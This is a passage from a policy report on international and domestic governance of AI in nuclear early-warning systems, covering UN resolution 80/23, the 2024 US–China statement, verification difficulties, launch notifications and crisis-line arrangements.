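The United States has a precedent in the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at nuclear weapons plants. Its experts can see classified information. The board can only make recommendations, but the Energy Secretary must respond to them publicly. A similar board for warning software would struggle to find people who understand machine learning, hold clearances and have no financial ties to the suppliers.

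Legislators have the most independence and control the money. Hart and Goldwater's Senate investigation and the report by Congress's auditors showed that Congress could examine NORAD's false alarms and publish much of what it found. However, both inquiries came after the failures, and a committee doesn't have the time or staff to review every retrained model.

These institutions would work best together. The inspector could decide on each approval, and a cleared panel could examine any decision and report to the legislature. If a minister overruled the inspector, the legislature's defence committee should hear about it within days. This could work in the United States, Britain and France. Russia and China have no legislature that could independently challenge the military, so an internal inspector is probably the most one can expect there. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether that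 inspector had ever refused a system.

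## Agreements between nuclear-armed states

Domestic testing and inspection protect a country from faults in its own warning software, but not from a false alarm in a rival's, which could be just as deadly. Most of the agreements that reduce this danger predate modern AI, and recent attempts to agree on AI itself have produced only general promises.

### The General Assembly resolution of 2025

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. In the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of these systems for as long as nuclear weapons exist. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The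 resolution is not legally binding. Mexico, which proposed it, said that it created no new mechanism or process, according to the UN transcript of *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

The General Assembly vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents: the nuclear-armed United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) by Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

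In a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States said the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They also repeated their promise of human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. According to RSIS, Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly took it up, and China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the text left out risks beyond command systems and ignored how much countries differ in managing those systems and in what they disclose.

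The objection about benefits has some merit for early warning, where AI could help crews dismiss false alarms. The Assembly mentioned benefits only for nuclear disarmament. Two countries without nuclear weapons made similar points, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, while Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. However, keeping people in control would not stop a military from using AI to find the cause of a false alarm. The three Western governments could have voted yes and put their view of the benefits on record.

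A more likely reason is that the nuclear powers did not want to create expectations that might limit them later. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, takes this view. It also reproduces Alice Saltini's comparison of official and expert writing, in which American authors want AI to improve attack assessment, Chinese authors want it to improve strategic warning, and Russian authors see it as useful for detecting threats quickly and predicting damage. Governments with such plans have reason to resist a rule when they cannot predict what it would restrict.

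Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also voted against a separate resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one in 2024. The American delegation warned that the text could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. Britain, France and China did not oppose that resolution, so some of the resistance in 2025 was specific to nuclear weapons, while some reflected Washington's own broader objection.

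### What the resolution leaves out

The General Assembly did not mention early warning in Resolution 80/23. It expressed concern about "shortened action and response windows" and misleading AI outputs, both of which could apply to warning. But it singled out the decision to launch as one of the most sensitive stages. American definitions of nuclear command, control and communications include early warning, so the demand for human control should cover American warning satellites and radars. A country that treats its warning system as separate from command and control could argue that the demand does not apply to it.

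Switzerland also pointed out that the text does not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. That gap matters more for warning than for launch, because a warning may pass through half a dozen programs before anyone sees it, while a launch order is a single decision.

Mexico softened its draft during the consultations to win wider support. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had become less ambitious, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported it. Its complaint is fair, since no nuclear-armed state voted for the weaker text.

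The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session, but a vote on a new text is unconfirmed. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties include five nuclear-armed states, did not address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

The clearest international wording on nuclear early warning came from parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which have renounced nuclear weapons. At a meeting on 4 December 2026, they called for human control and warned about AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems". All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Sitka Sentinel. The declaration may influence later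 texts, but it does not bind anyone who operates a nuclear warning system.

### The US–Chinese statement of 2024

*U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* reports that in May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western promise of human control. China partly did so on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

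The statement was an advance because China had not previously made one like it with the United States. But it is a political commitment, not a treaty, and the two governments did not define human control or agree on a way to check it. It also covers only the decision to launch, so, like the launch ban in the Senate committee's draft, it would not prevent a leader from ordering a launch in response to a false AI warning.

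The Western promise covers earlier stages of the process because it includes "informing" the decision. The same wording appeared in the final document of a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. China declined to endorse that document, though it may have objected to other parts.

Neither government has publicly extended the 2024 statement to early warning, although experts from both countries have proposed building on it. The Trump administration repeated the wider Western promise in the joint explanation of October 2025, which suggests that it still accepts the narrower one. The two governments could add to the 2024 statement a commitment to have a person compare every automated warning with separate evidence before it reaches the national leader.

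### Why promises about software are hard to verify

Under New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could visit a base and count the warheads on a missile, but warning software has nothing comparable for them to count.

If China promised to keep learned models out of its radar channel, American inspectors would need access to the code of one of China's most secret systems to check. An examination thorough enough to find a hidden learned model could also show which echoes the software tends to miss, and the United States could use that knowledge to disguise an attack. China would therefore have good reason to refuse inspection, even if it was keeping its promise.

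An inspection would also show only which software was installed that day. Building a missile silo takes months or years and is visible to satellites, but an engineer can replace a program in minutes. With some systems, such as the alert software that the Pentagon requested in 2026, changing the settings would be enough to break a promise of human control.

Cryptography can solve a small part of the problem. A government could give its rival a hash of the approved software, which is a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one value in the file would produce a different code. The hash reveals almost nothing about how the software works, and an inspector could later use it to check that the file was unchanged. But the inspector would also have to know that the warning centre was running that file and no second program beside it. That would require trusted equipment inside the centre,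 which brings back the problem of access.

### What other countries can observe

Governments can get more assurance from what they can observe. Launch notices are the easiest to check. If Russia announces the date and site of a missile test, American satellites will show whether the launch matched the notice.

Exercises provide weaker evidence. Other countries photograph them from space and listen to the radio traffic. If bombers move only after a series of calls between command centres, people are probably taking part in the decision. But observers cannot tell what evidence those people looked at, and crews may follow looser rules in a real crisis. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction allowed this for the release of reports.

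An adversary can compare a published procedure with what happens in exercises, and the publishing state's own legislators and officers can object if practice departs from it. The procedure could still be false or out of date.

A country could also declare that no data link connects its warning software to its launch equipment, but outsiders cannot confirm this. They can sometimes see that bombers are parked without weapons, or that warheads are stored away from their missiles. These arrangements are worth more than the declaration because they give people time to find an error, whatever software the country uses.

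### Launch notifications

Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have had to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any test launch of an ICBM or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. This prevents a real but harmless launch from being mistaken for an attack. It would have covered the four Soviet missile launches that led to an American threat assessment conference in March 1980.

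Other arrangements also provide for notice of missile launches, but their coverage varies. More than 140 countries, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India, have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a 2002 political commitment that includes giving notice of ballistic missile and space launches. Russia and China signed their own notification agreement in 2009 and extended it for ten years in 2020. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles.

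The most important gap is between the United States and China, which have no standing agreement to notify each other of missile launches. China told Washington before it fired an ICBM into the Pacific in September 2024, so it can give notice when it wants to. A formal agreement would matter more as China moves towards launching on warning, because its crews will have less time to identify an American missile test.

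Launch notices do not help with false alarms where there was no launch, as in 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles. Notices also have to reach the right people, and Norway's 1995 letter telling Russia about a rocket launch did not. Governments could reduce the risk of missed notices by sending them in a fixed digital format directly to the warning centres.

### The data centre that never opened

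In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. American and Russian officers were to work there side by side, receiving reports of missile launches from both countries' warning systems. The two countries had made a similar arrangement in Colorado around New Year 2000, when both governments feared that computers would mishandle the date. The Moscow centre never opened. Disagreements over taxes and legal liability delayed it, and relations later became too poor for the two countries to revive it.

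The centre would have given each side a second set of sensors, but its value in a crisis depends on whether the other side would tell the truth. Suppose an American commander thinks there is an even chance that a Russian attack is real, and the Russian officers report that their satellites show no launch. If Russia would send that report in any case, whether or not it had attacked, it is worth nothing and the chance stays at 50 per cent. In general, for a report that always arrives when the alarm is false,

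odds of an attack after the report = odds before × chance that an attacker could fake the report

If Russia could convincingly fake its data only half the time, the chance of a real attack would fall to 33 per cent, and if only one time in ten, to 9 per cent. A live feed both sides have compared for years would be much harder to fake than a telephone call, which is the best argument for running the centre every day and not only in emergencies.

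Shared data would be more useful if a third country had fired a missile, since neither Washington nor Moscow would have much reason to lie. It would also help after an accidental launch, when the responsible government would want to be believed. The officers would need to keep the other side's reports separate from their own sensor data. If fusion software merged the two, a false foreign report could lower the score of a real attack without the commander knowing why.

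Both countries would reveal something about what their sensors can detect. The plan dealt with this by sharing processed reports instead of raw images, and a new centre could do the same.

### Crisis lines

The oldest measure is the direct link between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963 and carries written messages. Since 1987 the two countries have also had Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed around the clock and pass on launch notices and other routine messages. Russia used this channel shortly before it fired the Oreshnik missile at Dnipro in 2024.

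A crisis line can stop a misunderstanding from growing over hours or days. It is much less useful when a submarine-launched missile may land in ten minutes, because translating a message and finding someone with the authority to answer could take most of that time. It also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023 China refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In 2022 India took two days to acknowledge publicly that it had accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately.

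Under a 1971 American–Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, each country must tell the other immediately if its missile warning system detects unidentified objects or if there are signs of interference with the system. The duty applies only when such an event could create a risk of nuclear war. A fault in a learned model does not clearly fit either description. The two governments could agree in a short exchange of letters that the duty also covers false alerts caused by software. This would need no inspections, and each side would learn about a fault in the other's system before misreading the other's reaction to it.

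### Procedures, past alarms and a pledge on alerts

Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures. This could correct dangerous misconceptions. If Chinese officers thought that American software could put bombers on alert by itself, they might treat any bomber movement as automatic and unstoppable. If the United States published a rule requiring an officer to check the evidence first, Chinese officers would have a reason to call Washington.

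Disclosing exact thresholds or the conditions for skipping a step could show an attacker when a warning system is slowest or least careful. Describing who must review a warning and what evidence they need carries much less of this risk. The redacted copy of STRATCOM's instruction shows that a government can release such a description while withholding the more sensitive details. Pakistan's point about differences in disclosure is reasonable, because a country with a small arsenal may depend more on secrecy. Such a country could start by disclosing a page or two.

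A joint study of past false alarms would be easier still. American and Russian engineers could compare what they know about those of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, and build a common set of test cases for new software. Most of the equipment involved is out of service, so the results would reveal little about today's systems. American, Soviet and Cuban veterans of the Cuban missile crisis set a good precedent at conferences between 1989 and 1992, where the Americans learned that Soviet forces in Cuba had had short-range nuclear weapons. Russia would have more to contribute to a study of false alarms than the United States, because it has published so little about the failure of its satellites in 1983.

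The measure most relevant to AI would be a mutual pledge that no AI output alone will raise the alert status of nuclear forces. The pledge would apply one step earlier than the 2024 statement, since forces usually go on alert before anyone decides to launch. It could prevent a cycle in which two countries' automated systems react to each other until both countries have bombers ready for take-off. Like a national rule on alerts, it should cover all automated output, not only AI output.

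Other countries can often see that forces have gone on alert, but not why, so a government could break this pledge without anyone finding out. The pledge would still be useful because commanders would have to write the rule into their procedures, and when one country's forces began to move, the other government would have an agreed right to ask who had checked the warning.

### What remains after New START

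New START expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier but said it would continue to give notice of launches under the 1988 agreement. The older arrangements do not depend on New START, so they stayed legally in force when it expired.

| American–Russian arrangement | What it can help prevent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link (1963) | A misunderstanding that grows over hours or days | In force |
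| Accidents agreement (1971) | Silence about an unexplained warning | In force |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987) | Delay in passing on notices | In force |
| Launch notifications (1988) | Mistaking a test for an attack | In force |
| Joint Data Exchange Center (2000) | Relying only on one's own sensors | Never opened |
| New START inspections and data exchanges (2011) | Misreading routine changes in the other side's forces | Ended |

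The last row matters for pre-launch detection. By early 2023 the United States and Russia had exchanged about 25,000 New START notifications, many of them about where missiles and bombers were and when they moved. Analysts could use these to recognise routine activity. Without them, both sides have to rely more on satellite images and the software that interprets them, and neither knows how well the other's software works.

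### Acting without an agreement

A government that doubts its rivals will keep their promises may see little point in making its own. ORF argues similarly that India, which faces two nuclear-armed neighbours, cannot risk a rigid doctrine while other nuclear powers change theirs. Still, there is little sign that India plans to automate its nuclear command, and it told a UN committee in October 2025 that human judgement and oversight are essential in military AI.

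That is a good reason not to give up a capability in exchange for a promise nobody can check. It is a weaker objection to most of the measures above, which do not require a country to give up any capability. A country that announces its tests, publishes its procedures or reports a software fault is less likely to be the victim of someone else's false alarm, whether or not the other side does the same. Only the data centre and the joint study need a partner from the start.

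Unilateral steps can also lead to reciprocal ones much faster than a treaty can. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American strategic bombers off alert and announced the withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons from abroad. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar Soviet measures eight days later. The two sides had not negotiated a text or a system of inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised on short-range weapons. The Soviet Union was close to collapse and eager for better relations, which is not true of Russia or China today.

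The United States could begin by giving China the same 24 hours' notice of missile tests that it gives Russia, and by publishing the rule on who must check a warning before bombers go on alert. Even if China did not respond, the United States would lose very little, and Chinese crews would be less likely to mistake an American test for an attack.
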